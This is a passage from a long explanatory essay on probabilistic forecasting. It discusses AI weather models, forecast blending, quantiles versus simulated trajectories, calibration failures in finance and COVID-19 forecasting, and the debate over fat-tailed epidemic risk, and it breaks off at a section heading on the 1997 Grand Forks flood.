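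Even with realistic detail, these models can be unreliable in some kinds of weather. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which are absent from their training data. GenCast still underestimates how strong tropical cyclones become. It was trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which also underestimates their strength, so a model that reproduces the detail in ERA5 will reproduce its weak cyclones too. In some AI models, small changes to the starting state grow less than they would in the real atmosphere.

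### What weather services run, and what blending adds

ECMWF has run AIFS, its AI model trained on squared error, operationally since 25 February 2025. In November 2026 it described bringing another AI system into real-time use. That system forecasts directly from observations, without the usual estimate of the current atmosphere. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) reports that ECMWF also issues experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Google runs a version of GenCast in its own forecasting service.

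Physics-based models are still necessary because they supply the starting states for most AI forecasts and the reconstructions of past weather that AI models learn from. Weather services can also combine the two kinds of forecast. Trotta and colleagues tested this at 569 Australian weather stations over about 16 weeks in 2024. Adding AIFS to a blend of two ECMWF physics-based forecasts made the blend significantly more accurate, even when AIFS was not the best of the three.

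Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, did the same with an AI ensemble. They forecast temperatures at British weather stations between November 2024 and January 2025 by blending AIFS-CRPS with MOGREPS-UK, the UK Met Office's detailed regional ensemble. They gave the better model at each forecast range 80% of the weight and the other 20%. MOGREPS-UK was more accurate for the first four days and AIFS-CRPS on the fifth, but the blend was more accurate than either on all five days.

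This kind of blending doesn't bring back the blurred map, because it averages probabilities. If one model gives a 100% chance that the storm will hit town A and another gives a 100% chance that it will hit town B instead, an equal blend gives each town a 50% chance of a full storm, whereas averaging the two maps would show half a storm over both.

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues also show why blending helps. If two forecasts have CRPS values $S_1$ and $S_2$ and the first has weight *w*, the score of the blend is

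$$wS_1+(1-w)S_2-w(1-w)\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F_1(z)-F_2(z)\big)^2dz,$$

where $F_1(z)$ and $F_2(z)$ are the probabilities that the two forecasts give to a value of *z* or less. The integral measures how much the forecasts disagree, and it can't be negative. A blend therefore always scores at least as well as the weighted average of its parts, but it beats the better part only if they disagree enough.

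Blending MOGREPS-UK with ENS worked almost as well as blending it with AIFS-CRPS, so the gain did not depend on one of the models being AI. Blending ECMWF's two models, ENS and AIFS-CRPS, helped less, probably because AIFS-CRPS was trained on data made with ECMWF's physics-based model and makes similar errors. Two days ahead, disagreement between the models reduced the score by about 12% for MOGREPS-UK with AIFS-CRPS, 11% for MOGREPS-UK with ENS and 9% for ENS with AIFS-CRPS.

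A blend of all three, with half the weight on MOGREPS-UK, was the most accurate and had the best match between spread and error. The researchers chose the weights using the same months they tested the blends on, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should. Trotta and colleagues avoided this by fitting their weights on half the data and testing them on the other half, and their blend still improved.

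## Are quantiles for each date enough, or are whole simulated futures needed?

Epidemiologists and businesses often publish a separate set of quantiles for each date, which charts show as a shaded band around a central line. The band can be correct on every date and still give a badly wrong idea of the height of the peak, the total or the length of a crisis. Similarly, an AI weather model can give every town the right chance of a storm and still produce maps with two storms or none when there should be one.

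### A band that misses every peak

Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, invented an island called Transmithaca to show the problem. Its epidemiologists know everything about an approaching virus except when it will arrive, so they simulate the same epidemic with many different starting dates. In every simulation, the number of people infected peaks above 4,000. But the epidemiologists publish only the quantiles for each date, so the islanders prepare for a peak between 2,000 and 3,000.

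Quantiles for each date can hide an epidemic's peak. Suppose an epidemic lasts five weeks, with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 cases, and is equally likely to start in any of the next ten weeks. In week 7, there is a 10% chance of 4,000 cases, a 20% chance of 2,000, a 20% chance of 1,000 and a 50% chance of none. The median is therefore zero, the mean is 1,000 and the 0.9 quantile is 2,000. These figures are the same for every week from 5 to 10, so a chart of them would show a flat band that never rises above 2,000, even though the epidemic is certain to reach 4,000.

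These quantiles are correct, and a clinic that only needs to plan for week 7 can use them. But anyone who reads the top of the band as the likely height of the peak will be wrong, because each simulated epidemic peaks in a different week, and when one is at its peak, most of the others are much lower.

Real simulations differ in more than their starting dates, but Juul and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts they had helped to make for Denmark in 2020. One set contained 500 simulated curves of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions from May to October, assuming that Danes stopped social distancing. Of these curves, 67% peaked above the 75th percentile for the date of their peak. The share was 54% under moderate assumptions about distancing and 38% under the best case. It would have been 25% in all three cases if the curves had never crossed.

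One remedy is to rank whole curves instead of the values on each date. The forecaster draws 50 of the 500 curves at random and marks the area between the lowest and highest of them on every date. Any of the 500 curves that stays inside this area from start to finish gets a point. After 100 draws, the curves with the most points count as the most central, and the forecaster shades the area that the most central half covers. Other versions give partial credit for each date a curve is inside the area, or rank the curves by the height of their peaks.

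The shaded area then reaches as high as the central curves, but it can still mislead. In the ten-week example, it would reach 4,000 for several weeks in a row, which could look like one long crisis, although no single epidemic stays at 4,000 for more than a week. Juul and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to compare the ranking methods.

Their other remedy avoids this difficulty because the forecaster states a specific condition, such as at least 300 new patients a day for 20 days in a row, and counts the curves that meet it. If all the curves are equally likely and half meet the condition, the estimated risk is 50%. In the Danish set without distancing, fewer than half of the curves ever reached 200 admissions in a day, and fewer than 1% had at least 400 admissions a day for 40 days in a row.

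### The same days, a different total

Quantiles for each date leave out how the dates are related. Suppose a hospital will admit either 10 or 30 patients on Monday, with equal probability, and the same is true of Tuesday. These forecasts fully describe each day, but the two days could be related in several ways.

| How the days are related | Two-day total | Standard deviation of total | Chance that total exceeds 50 | Chance of 30 patients on at least one day |
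|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 20 or 60 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Independent | 20, 40 or 60 | 14 | 25% | 75% |
| Always opposite | 40 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

If ρ is the correlation between the days, the variance of the total is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_1+Y_2)=\operatorname{Var}(Y_1)+\operatorname{Var}(Y_2)+2\rho\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(Y_1)\operatorname{Var}(Y_2)}=200(1+\rho).$$

The forecast for each day determines the two variances but not the correlation ρ between the days. Assuming that the days move together gives the highest risk of running out of a two-day stock of medicine but the lowest risk of having at least one day with too few beds, so that assumption isn't always the cautious one.

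Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take any continuous distributions for two or more dates. At least two joint distributions, which give probabilities to combinations of values across the dates, match all of them and still disagree about events that depend on the path. The proof uses a theorem by the mathematician Abe Sklar. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ give the probability of a value at or below a given level on each day, every joint distribution has the form

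$$P(Y_1\le y_1,\;Y_2\le y_2)=C\big(F_1(y_1),F_2(y_2)\big).$$

The function *C*, called a copula, fully describes how the days are related. For independent days, $C(u,v)=uv$, so the chance that both days are at or below their medians is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. For days that always move together, $C(u,v)=\min(u,v)$, which gives 50%. For days that always move in opposite directions, $C(u,v)=\max(u+v-1,0)$, which gives zero. All three functions leave the forecast for each day unchanged.

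Forecasts for single dates still limit the probability of an event that spans several dates. If a hospital has a 1% chance of overflowing on each of 14 days, its chance of overflowing at least once is between 1% and 14%. That may be enough for a decision, but the limits are often too wide to help. For example, if an engineer has a 95% prediction interval for a computer system's load in each of the next 24 hours, the chance that the load stays inside all 24 intervals is 95% if the hourly loads move together perfectly and 29% if they are independent. Under other forms of dependence, it could be as low as zero.

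Forecasters often simplify by assuming that dates are independent, but Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that this usually underestimates how long high or low values last. If air pollution has a 30% chance of exceeding the legal limit on each of four days, the chance of exceeding it on all four is 0.8% if the days are independent. If one stagnant mass of air causes the pollution on all four days, the chance could be close to 30%.

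Adding up monthly quantiles to get a quantile for the year assumes that costs in all the months move together perfectly. Suppose a company's costs in each month follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10,000. Each month's 0.9 quantile is about $12,800 above its mean, so the twelve quantiles add up to about $154,000 above the expected annual cost. If the months are independent, the correct 0.9 quantile for the year is only about $44,000 above the expected annual cost.

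This problem is easy to solve with whole simulated futures. *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead*, a Minimize Regret blog post on business forecasting, recommends adding up the costs within each simulated year and then taking quantiles of the totals. It applies the same method to a shop that has 900 units in stock, waits two months for deliveries and accepts a 10% risk of running out. The shop adds up demand month by month in each simulated future, finds the first month by which stock has run out in more than 10% of the futures, and orders two months before that.

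### Four forms of forecast

Perez-Diaz and colleagues sort forecasts into four forms and work out which questions each can be used to answer. A trajectory is one simulated future with a value for every date.

| Form | What it contains | Questions it can answer directly | What it needs for other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | One number for each date | Expected total, if the numbers are means | Past errors, which can give intervals but not reliable probabilities of events |
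| Quantile | Several quantiles for each date | Range of likely values on one date | An assumption about how the dates are related, and another about the tails |
| Parametric | A distribution from a chosen family for each date, such as a normal or negative binomial | Probability of any value on one date, and expected total | An assumption about how the dates are related |
| Trajectory | Many complete futures | All of these, plus totals, peaks, the date of first crossing a threshold and the length of a crisis | More simulations if the event is rare |

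Trajectories convert easily to the other forms. A forecaster can take all the simulated values for one date and calculate their mean or quantiles, or fit a distribution to them. This discards the links between dates, and the forecaster can't recover them from the result.

To turn quantiles into a parametric forecast, the forecaster has to choose a family of distributions. If the median number of weekly admissions is 100 and the 0.9 quantile is 200, the 0.99 quantile is 282 under a normal distribution that fits both values and 352 under a lognormal one. Turning either quantiles or a parametric forecast into trajectories also requires a copula, which the forecaster has to estimate from past data or assume.

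Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed time-series foundation models published up to October 2025 and found that two-thirds gave only point or parametric forecasts. Of the 53 models they list, 28 gave points, 7 gave parametric forecasts, 7 gave quantiles and 11 gave trajectories. The share depends on how they classified a few models. For example, they list DeepAR and TACTiS-2 as parametric, although both can represent links between dates. Counting those two as trajectory models would lower the share from 66% to 62%.

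Models released since then have mostly moved from points to quantiles. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading models, including Google's TimesFM-3, Toto 2.0 and t0-gamma, give separate quantiles for each date. Amazon's original Chronos produced whole futures, but its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, produce quantiles, which their developers found faster and more accurate. Users now get better forecasts for single dates, but they no longer get direct answers about totals and peaks.

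### Can a forecaster add the missing links afterwards?

Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, propose a way to turn forecasts for single dates into trajectories. The forecaster measures the correlation between consecutive past values, then uses a copula to correlate the future dates to the same degree. If the correlation is strong and Monday's simulated value is at its 0.9 quantile, Tuesday's will probably be at a high quantile too. This takes one run of the model, so it is far faster than generating each future one step at a time.

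PathFM, a model from Amazon and the California Institute of Technology, produces trajectories directly by turning random noise into a complete future for one or more series, much as GenCast does for weather maps. Each accurate future originally took ten or more runs of the network, so the researchers trained a faster version that needs only one or two. The smaller of its two sizes produces 32 futures in about 52 milliseconds on a single GPU.

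To compare the two approaches, Yao and colleagues needed scores that detect wrong links between dates, and CRPS calculated date by date cannot do that. One of the scores they used, the energy score, extends CRPS to whole trajectories:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

Here *y* is the actual series, *X* and *X′* are trajectories drawn independently from the forecast, and the bars mean the straight-line distance between two trajectories, with each date as a dimension. In the hospital example, suppose Monday and Tuesday really are always the same. All three forecasts in the table then have a CRPS of 5 on each day, but their energy scores are 7.1 for the forecast in which the days are always the same, 8.5 for independent days and 12.9 for opposite days. Lower is better, so only the energy score can be used to identify the correct forecast.

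Yao and colleagues built a benchmark of 94 forecasting tasks that combines six scores, including ones for the total, the maximum and the date of first crossing a threshold. The larger version of PathFM came first with 0.546 (higher is better). But TimesFM-3 scored 0.545 after the researchers linked its quantiles with Baron and colleagues' method, and the difference was not statistically significant. TimesFM-3 did better on a separate benchmark that scores each date by itself, with 0.490 against 0.474.

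Good quantiles combined with a simple correlation can therefore compete with a model designed to produce trajectories, but the correlation misses some of the dependence between dates. Yao and colleagues rearranged PathFM's own simulated values for each date into new trajectories, using only the correlation from past data. These scored significantly worse than the originals, even though the distribution for every date was identical. PathFM's lead over TimesFM-3 was largest when the models were given only 64 past values, probably because a short record gives a poor estimate of the correlation.

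### Why forecast hubs ask for quantiles

Public health agencies face the same choice when they use forecast hubs, which collect forecasts from many research teams in a common format so that the agencies can compare and combine them. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* asked teams each week for quantiles of flu hospital admissions in the current week and the next three, nationally and for each state. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* requires quantiles of hospital admissions from every team and makes trajectories optional.

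COVID-19 hubs typically use 23 quantiles per week, the median and the ends of 11 prediction intervals. A four-week forecast for one state is then 92 numbers, compared with 400 for a hundred trajectories. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, note that teams can store quantiles in small spreadsheet files and handle them with little technical skill, which helped when hubs had to start quickly in an emergency. Hubs that accept quantiles can also include more kinds of model, because a team that uses quantile regression may have no trajectories to submit.

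Quantiles are easy to score as well. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard for epidemic forecasts. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is the width *u* − *l*, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. A 90% interval from 50 to 200 admissions has a penalty of 150 if the outcome is 190. If the outcome is 230, the penalty is 150 + 20 × 30 = 750. The full score is a weighted average of the penalties for all the intervals and the error of the median. It approximates CRPS and, like CRPS, is calculated separately for each week.

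If a hub knows which other questions matter, it can ask for quantiles of those answers too. CDC's flu hub had separate targets for the week and size of the season's peak, so these did not have to be worked out from the weekly quantiles. But every new question needs a new target, and the answers can contradict each other. A team might give a 50% chance of more than 100 admissions this week but only a 30% chance of more than 100 this week and next combined, which is impossible because the two-week total includes this week's admissions.

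The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub replaced quantiles with simulated futures in mid-2022, asking each team for up to 100 under each of four sets of assumptions about vaccines. Sherratt and colleagues analysed 5,920 of these futures for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, from five teams. They could count the waves in each future, measure the peaks and add up the cases. In about 10% of the futures, total cases were higher than in the previous year, a share they could not have calculated from weekly quantiles.

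Their comparison also shows a danger in how hubs combine quantiles. For Spain, pooling all the trajectories put the top of the 98% interval at an average of 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people, but taking the median of the three models' quantiles put it at only 173. The median can leave out a large wave that only one model predicts. If three models put the top of the interval at 150, 170 and 2,000, the median is 170.

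However, that loss came from how the quantiles were combined, not from the quantiles themselves. When Sherratt and colleagues used the quantiles to estimate each model's distribution and then pooled those distributions, the result was almost identical to that from pooling the trajectories. The central estimates hardly differed between methods. So for judging the situation in a particular week, a hub loses little by collecting quantiles instead of trajectories, provided it combines them carefully.

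A hub can also reweight trajectories after collecting them. Sherratt and colleagues gave more weight to trajectories that had so far matched the real data, without asking any team to rerun its model. This often narrowed the range, but the typical weighted interval score improved by only about 1%.

American hubs have begun to collect trajectories alongside quantiles. The Variant Nowcast Hub collects samples of the shares of different coronavirus variants and scores them with the energy score, according to *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026). In its 2025–26 pilot, CDC's flu hub let teams add exactly 100 trajectories to their quantile forecasts. It asked teams to submit only trajectories whose weeks were properly connected, not samples drawn afterwards from their quantiles. Hubverse's *forecast data*, a set of examples for hub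 software, converts flu quantiles into samples with a copula, so the links between weeks come from the choice of copula rather than from the team's epidemic model.

A hundred simulated trajectories are enough to estimate a typical peak or total, but there is a 37% chance that none of them will include an event with a 1% probability.

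## How often are published forecast distributions themselves wrong?

Quantiles and simulated futures improve on a single number only if their spread is about right. If a hospital plans for 90 to 110 patients when a realistic range is 50 to 200, the narrow range can do more harm than an average alone, because planners will feel safe ignoring everything outside it.

Researchers check the spread by measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated range. An 80% prediction interval should cover about 80% of outcomes, but many ranges cover far fewer than they should. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as half the time.

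### Finance executives and economists

From June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University asked US finance executives every quarter to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Each executive gave an expected return, a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% prediction interval. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed 13,346 of these forecasts and found that the actual return fell inside the interval only 36% of the time.

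The intervals were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80% of historical one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. If returns follow a normal distribution, a perfectly centred 14.5-point interval would contain about 34% of them. The narrow width is therefore enough to explain the poor coverage.

In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) studied 14,800 forecasts by executives over 12 years and found no systematic bias in the expected returns. The average forecast and the average actual return were both about 5%, according to Benefits Canada, a trade publication. Anyone who checked only these averages would have thought the executives understood the market well.

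These surveys contain fewer independent tests than forecasts, because all the executives in one quarter were forecasting the same return. The 13,346 forecasts cover only 40 overlapping one-year periods, in a decade with two market crashes. But even in the calmest quarters, coverage was only 59%. It was worst when markets were turbulent, when executives lowered their low figures, but not by enough.

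Professional economists seem to judge their uncertainty better over short periods. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia regularly asks a panel of them for the probability that growth and inflation will fall in various ranges. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compared the squared errors of these forecasts from 1982 to 2022 with the variances implied by the economists' probabilities. The ratio of squared error to variance should average 1. It was between 2 and 4 for forecasts one to two years ahead, which means they were too narrow, and below 1 for those less than a year ahead, which were slightly too wide.

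If errors are normal, a ratio of 2 reduces the coverage of an 80% interval to 64%, and a ratio of 4 reduces it to 48%. But these ratios are uncertain. The ratio for growth was clearly above 1 only beyond six quarters, and the ratio for inflation was never clearly different from 1.

The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a worse result from the same survey. Across 16,559 forecasts since 1968, the economists were 53% confident on average and correct 23% of the time. These figures combine all the forecasts, so they don't show whether the short-range ones were any better.

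### COVID-19 forecasts when cases were changing fastest

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The forecasts were made between July 2020 and December 2021 and covered weekly reported cases one to four weeks ahead. About 9.4 million were for counties, so the researchers analysed national, state and county forecasts separately.

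Only one model's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at all three levels, and the worst model's covered 23%. The 50% intervals were also too narrow, and no model's covered more than 36% of outcomes at any level.

Coverage was lowest when cases were rising or falling quickly. As the winter wave began in November 2020, the hub's main ensemble, which used the median of the teams' quantiles, had coverage below 50% across the states, even for forecasts one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew, and CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. Most teams predicted too few cases when cases were rising and too many when they were falling. They were most likely to forecast a clear increase for weeks when cases were peaking.

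The hub also ran a simple baseline, which predicted that cases would stay at the latest week's level and based its spread on past changes. Only 7 of 22 models scored better than this baseline in state-level forecasts. Its wider intervals helped it beat most teams even while cases were rising or falling, when a flat forecast is sure to be wrong.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* also found that about two thirds of the models did no better than assuming constant cases. Unlike Lopez and colleagues, who ranked the hub's ensemble among the most reliable forecasts, it found no advantage for ensembles. This may be because it scored forecasts by absolute percentage error, which ignores their spread, and one of the ensemble's strengths was that it combined the uncertainty of many models.

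Forecasts of deaths were more reliable, probably because reported cases gave modellers an early warning. Nothing comparable gave early warning of cases.

### Models trained on many other series

Foundation models for time series have done better in tests of calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* tested five and found them consistently better calibrated than the two other methods. Their intervals did not generally tend to be too narrow or too wide.

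That is encouraging, but *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that such conclusions can depend on how far ahead the forecasts go and how researchers combine the results. Intervals that are too wide one day ahead and too narrow ten days ahead can have the right coverage on average, much as the errors for the retailer's two shops cancelled out.

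A test may also leave out the tails. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) compares methods for building 95% intervals around foundation models' forecasts. It could not include the models' own intervals because the models report only the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, which allow at most an 80% interval. Perez-Diaz and colleagues consider extrapolating from such quantiles to the 0.01 or 0.99 quantile unreliable. A model can therefore be well calibrated at every quantile it reports and still not give a risk manager a reliable estimate of the worst day in a hundred.

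Language models can also give a distribution when asked. Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, designed a study to compare the models' certainty with people's. The study measures how far each stated distribution spreads from its centre on average, and treats the distribution as overconfident if that spread is smaller than the true distribution's.

### Why the spread comes out too narrow

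One common cause is that forecasters treat estimated parameters as if they were known. Suppose a forecaster calculates the mean and standard deviation of five past values from a normal distribution, then publishes the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations as a 95% interval. The next value will fall inside that interval only 85% of the time, because five values are too few to estimate the mean and standard deviation precisely. With ten past values, it will fall inside 91% of the time.

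Exponential growth magnifies this kind of error. If *r* is the weekly growth rate of an epidemic, cases multiply by $e^{rt}$ in *t* weeks. Suppose epidemiologists estimate *r* at 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1. Their central forecast is an 11-fold increase after eight weeks, but the 95% range for *r* implies increases from 2.3-fold to 53-fold. If they treated 0.3 as exact, they would leave out almost all of that range.

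Using only one model has a similar effect. Suppose two equally plausible models predict 100 and 140 hospital admissions, each with a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster who uses only the first model will publish a 95% interval of about 80 to 120. If the second model is right, that interval has a 2% chance of containing the outcome. Giving both models equal weight raises the forecast's standard deviation to 22.

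Forecast distributions fitted to calm periods are also too narrow for turbulent ones. If the standard deviation of the errors triples after a forecaster has fitted a 95% interval, the interval will contain only 49% of outcomes. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that a standard test can miss such a change. One inflation model's forecasts for more than three months ahead looked well calibrated in the 1990s, but evidence against their calibration rose steeply during the 2008–09 financial crisis. A standard test of the whole record found a problem only in the 12-month forecasts.

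The far tail is harder still because forecasters have few examples of it. They have to assume its shape, and even a large set of simulations can fall short, as it did for earthquake counts in China in the month of the Wenchuan earthquake.

### When the average itself is unstable

With a very heavy tail, the average becomes almost impossible to estimate from data. Take a power law in which the smallest possible outcome is 1 and

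$$P(X>x)=x^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent α controls how quickly large outcomes become rare. The mean is α/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less.

With α = 1.13, the mean is 8.7, but 91% of outcomes are below it. The most extreme fraction *p* of outcomes contributes a share

$$p^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}=p^{0.115}$$

of the mean. The top 1% of outcomes therefore supply 59% of the mean, and outcomes rarer than one in a million supply 20%. As in the multiplicative coin-flip game, most samples miss the very rare outcomes, so their averages are too low.

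| Number of observations | Typical (median) sample average | Share of the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 21% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.3 | 84% |

More data reduces the shortfall very slowly. The probability that the sample average is too low falls only from 91% for a single observation towards 1/α, or 88%, for very large samples.

The standard error does not reveal this underestimate. A typical sample of 100 has an average of 4.6 and a standard error of about 1, so the standard 95% confidence interval for the mean ends below 7, well short of the true mean of 8.7. The large outcomes missing from the sample would have raised both the average and the standard error.

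According to *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020), a forecaster would need $10^{14}$ observations of a fat-tailed variable with a tail exponent of about 1.13 to estimate its mean as reliably as 30 observations would allow for a normal variable.

They also show how an ordinary-looking growth rate can produce a tail this heavy. Suppose *r*, the total growth over some period, follows an exponential distribution with parameter λ, so that the chance of exceeding any value *u* is $e^{-\lambda u}$. If the final size is $X=e^{r}$, then

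$$P(X>x)=P(r>\ln x)=e^{-\lambda\ln x}=x^{-\lambda}.$$

In their simulation λ was 1/2. The mean of *r* was therefore only 2, while the mean of *X* was infinite.

### Had COVID-19 forecasting failed?

Taleb and colleagues were writing in a debate in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. On the other side, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that epidemic models had performed too badly for governments to base drastic measures on them without better data.

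The best evidence from Ioannidis and colleagues is a set of forecasts that missed badly. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month if the state of Georgia reopened, but 896 people died. Some forecasts missed even though they gave a range. For the 2009 swine flu pandemic, modellers predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, but 457 people died. Ioannidis and colleagues blamed poor early data and unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone being equally likely to meet everyone else.

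A forecast's upper limit should usually be higher than the outcome, so a high upper limit does not by itself show that the forecast was wrong. In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a columnist who attacked an epidemiologist's past forecasts by comparing their upper limits with the actual deaths. Gelman also points out that Ioannidis had made a poor forecast himself. In April 2020 Ioannidis estimated that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die of COVID-19 that season, but the toll had passed 120,000 by the end of June. Ioannidis and colleagues acknowledge that one of them made forecasts that failed.

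Taleb and colleagues thought that counting hits and misses was the wrong test. If most outcomes are far below the mean and a few are enormous, you can tell very little from one outcome about whether the forecast was sound, and even a correct single number describes the risk poorly. People also respond to forecasts, so a warning may prevent the disaster it describes. Ioannidis and colleagues distrusted that defence because modellers could use it to excuse any forecast that was too high. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe the same epidemic without the response.

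The claim about heavy tails rests on *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), a study of deaths in major epidemics over about 2,500 years. The study estimated a tail exponent below 1, which would make the mean number of deaths per epidemic infinite. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the real mean is finite, but it depends heavily on epidemics larger than any in the data.

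Ioannidis and colleagues objected that the 72 epidemics in the data were the most famous in history, chosen from millions of outbreaks. Taleb and colleagues replied that the study covered only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that a study of extremes is supposed to leave out small outbreaks. They added that random samples of 30 of the 72 epidemics gave similar exponents.

The reply works for small outbreaks, because adding them makes a disaster rarer per outbreak without changing the exponent of the tail. It doesn't work if historians missed many epidemics that killed slightly more than 1,000 people. Suppose the true exponent is 1, and 1,000 epidemics killed more than 1,000 people, including 100 that killed more than 10,000. If records survive for all of those 100 but only a third of the other 900, the record contains 400 epidemics instead of 1,000. The apparent exponent between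 the two thresholds is log₁₀(400/100), or about 0.6, so the tail looks heavier than it is. Random selections from the recorded epidemics would not reveal the missing ones.

The two sides also disagreed about how to use an extreme forecast. Taleb and colleagues compared early action against a pandemic to the Dutch practice of building dikes for extreme sea levels instead of average ones. Ioannidis and colleagues answered that a long lockdown was more like abandoning the Netherlands. They asked whether governments should prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and at what cost. This objection is strong because a heavy tail alone does not determine how much a precaution is worth.

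The two groups agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Ioannidis and colleagues said serious modellers use the full predictive distribution for skewed outcomes, and they accepted strict precautions early in an outbreak, when little is known. The groups disagreed mainly about what should happen later. Ioannidis and colleagues expected new data to make extreme scenarios less relevant, while Taleb and colleagues maintained that the shape of the tail would stay the same.

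Gelman concluded that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard." Taleb and colleagues thought even this was too optimistic, because a small error in the probability of a catastrophe can cause a very large error in expected harm.

Their argument is convincing for total deaths in a future pandemic, but it does not show that short-range forecasts are useless. Most of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's models beat the baseline at predicting deaths a few weeks ahead.

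### What forecasters can repair

A forecaster can widen intervals that have been too narrow in the past. Assuming normal errors, making the finance executives' intervals about 2.7 times as wide would give them 80% coverage overall. But the same multiplier would give about 97% coverage in the calmest quarters, so coverage in the turbulent ones would still be too low. Boutros and colleagues found that the executives did widen their ranges after a miss, but the ranges were still far too narrow.

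Automatic methods keep adjusting as new outcomes arrive. Adaptive conformal inference, one of the methods in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, changes the miss rate that the forecaster asks for. For a 95% interval, the rule is

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\gamma\,(0.05-e_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the current miss rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and $e_t$ is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The comparison used γ = 0.005, so each miss lowers the rate by 0.00475. Starting from 0.05, it takes ten misses in a row to reach 0.0025, which corresponds to a 99.75% interval. With weekly forecasts that takes ten weeks, by which time an epidemic wave may have peaked. A larger γ reacts faster but makes the intervals jump around in normal times.

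*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that foundation models need no training on the user's own data, so the user can keep more of it to measure past errors for recalibration. The survey still lists changing conditions as one of the main difficulties. New government rules are a common example. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy* (Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) reports that they made COVID-19 forecasts less accurate.

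Combining models helps when they disagree, as it did for the British temperature forecasts, but it cannot correct an assumption they all share. Of the 26 COVID-19 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, only three assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Giving more weight to models with better past scores did not improve on the simple median, probably because the records were short and teams joined and dropped out.

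An explicit tail model helps with outcomes more extreme than any on record. For the power law above, 100 observations give the exponent a standard error of about 0.11, so its 95% range is roughly 0.91 to 1.35. The mean could be anywhere from 3.9 to infinity. But the chance of an outcome above 100 is between 0.2% and 1.5%, so a forecaster who can't estimate the mean may still be able to estimate the chance of passing a threshold precisely enough for some decisions.

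The fitted tail still describes only past epidemics. Taleb and colleagues argue that growing global travel makes the historical gaps between pandemics a poor guide to current risk, while Ioannidis and colleagues argue that modern science can identify a pathogen and protect the people most at risk. We can't tell from an exponent fitted to 2,500 years of epidemics which of these changes matters more.

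## Do people decide better when they are shown the spread?

A well-calibrated forecast distribution does little good if the people who receive it plan for only one number from it. The April 1997 flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, shows how this can happen. The US National Weather Service later investigated how it had made its forecasts and how local people had understood them. Psychologists have also run experiments to test whether people choose better when they can see the uncertainty.

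### Forty-nine feet at Grand Forks

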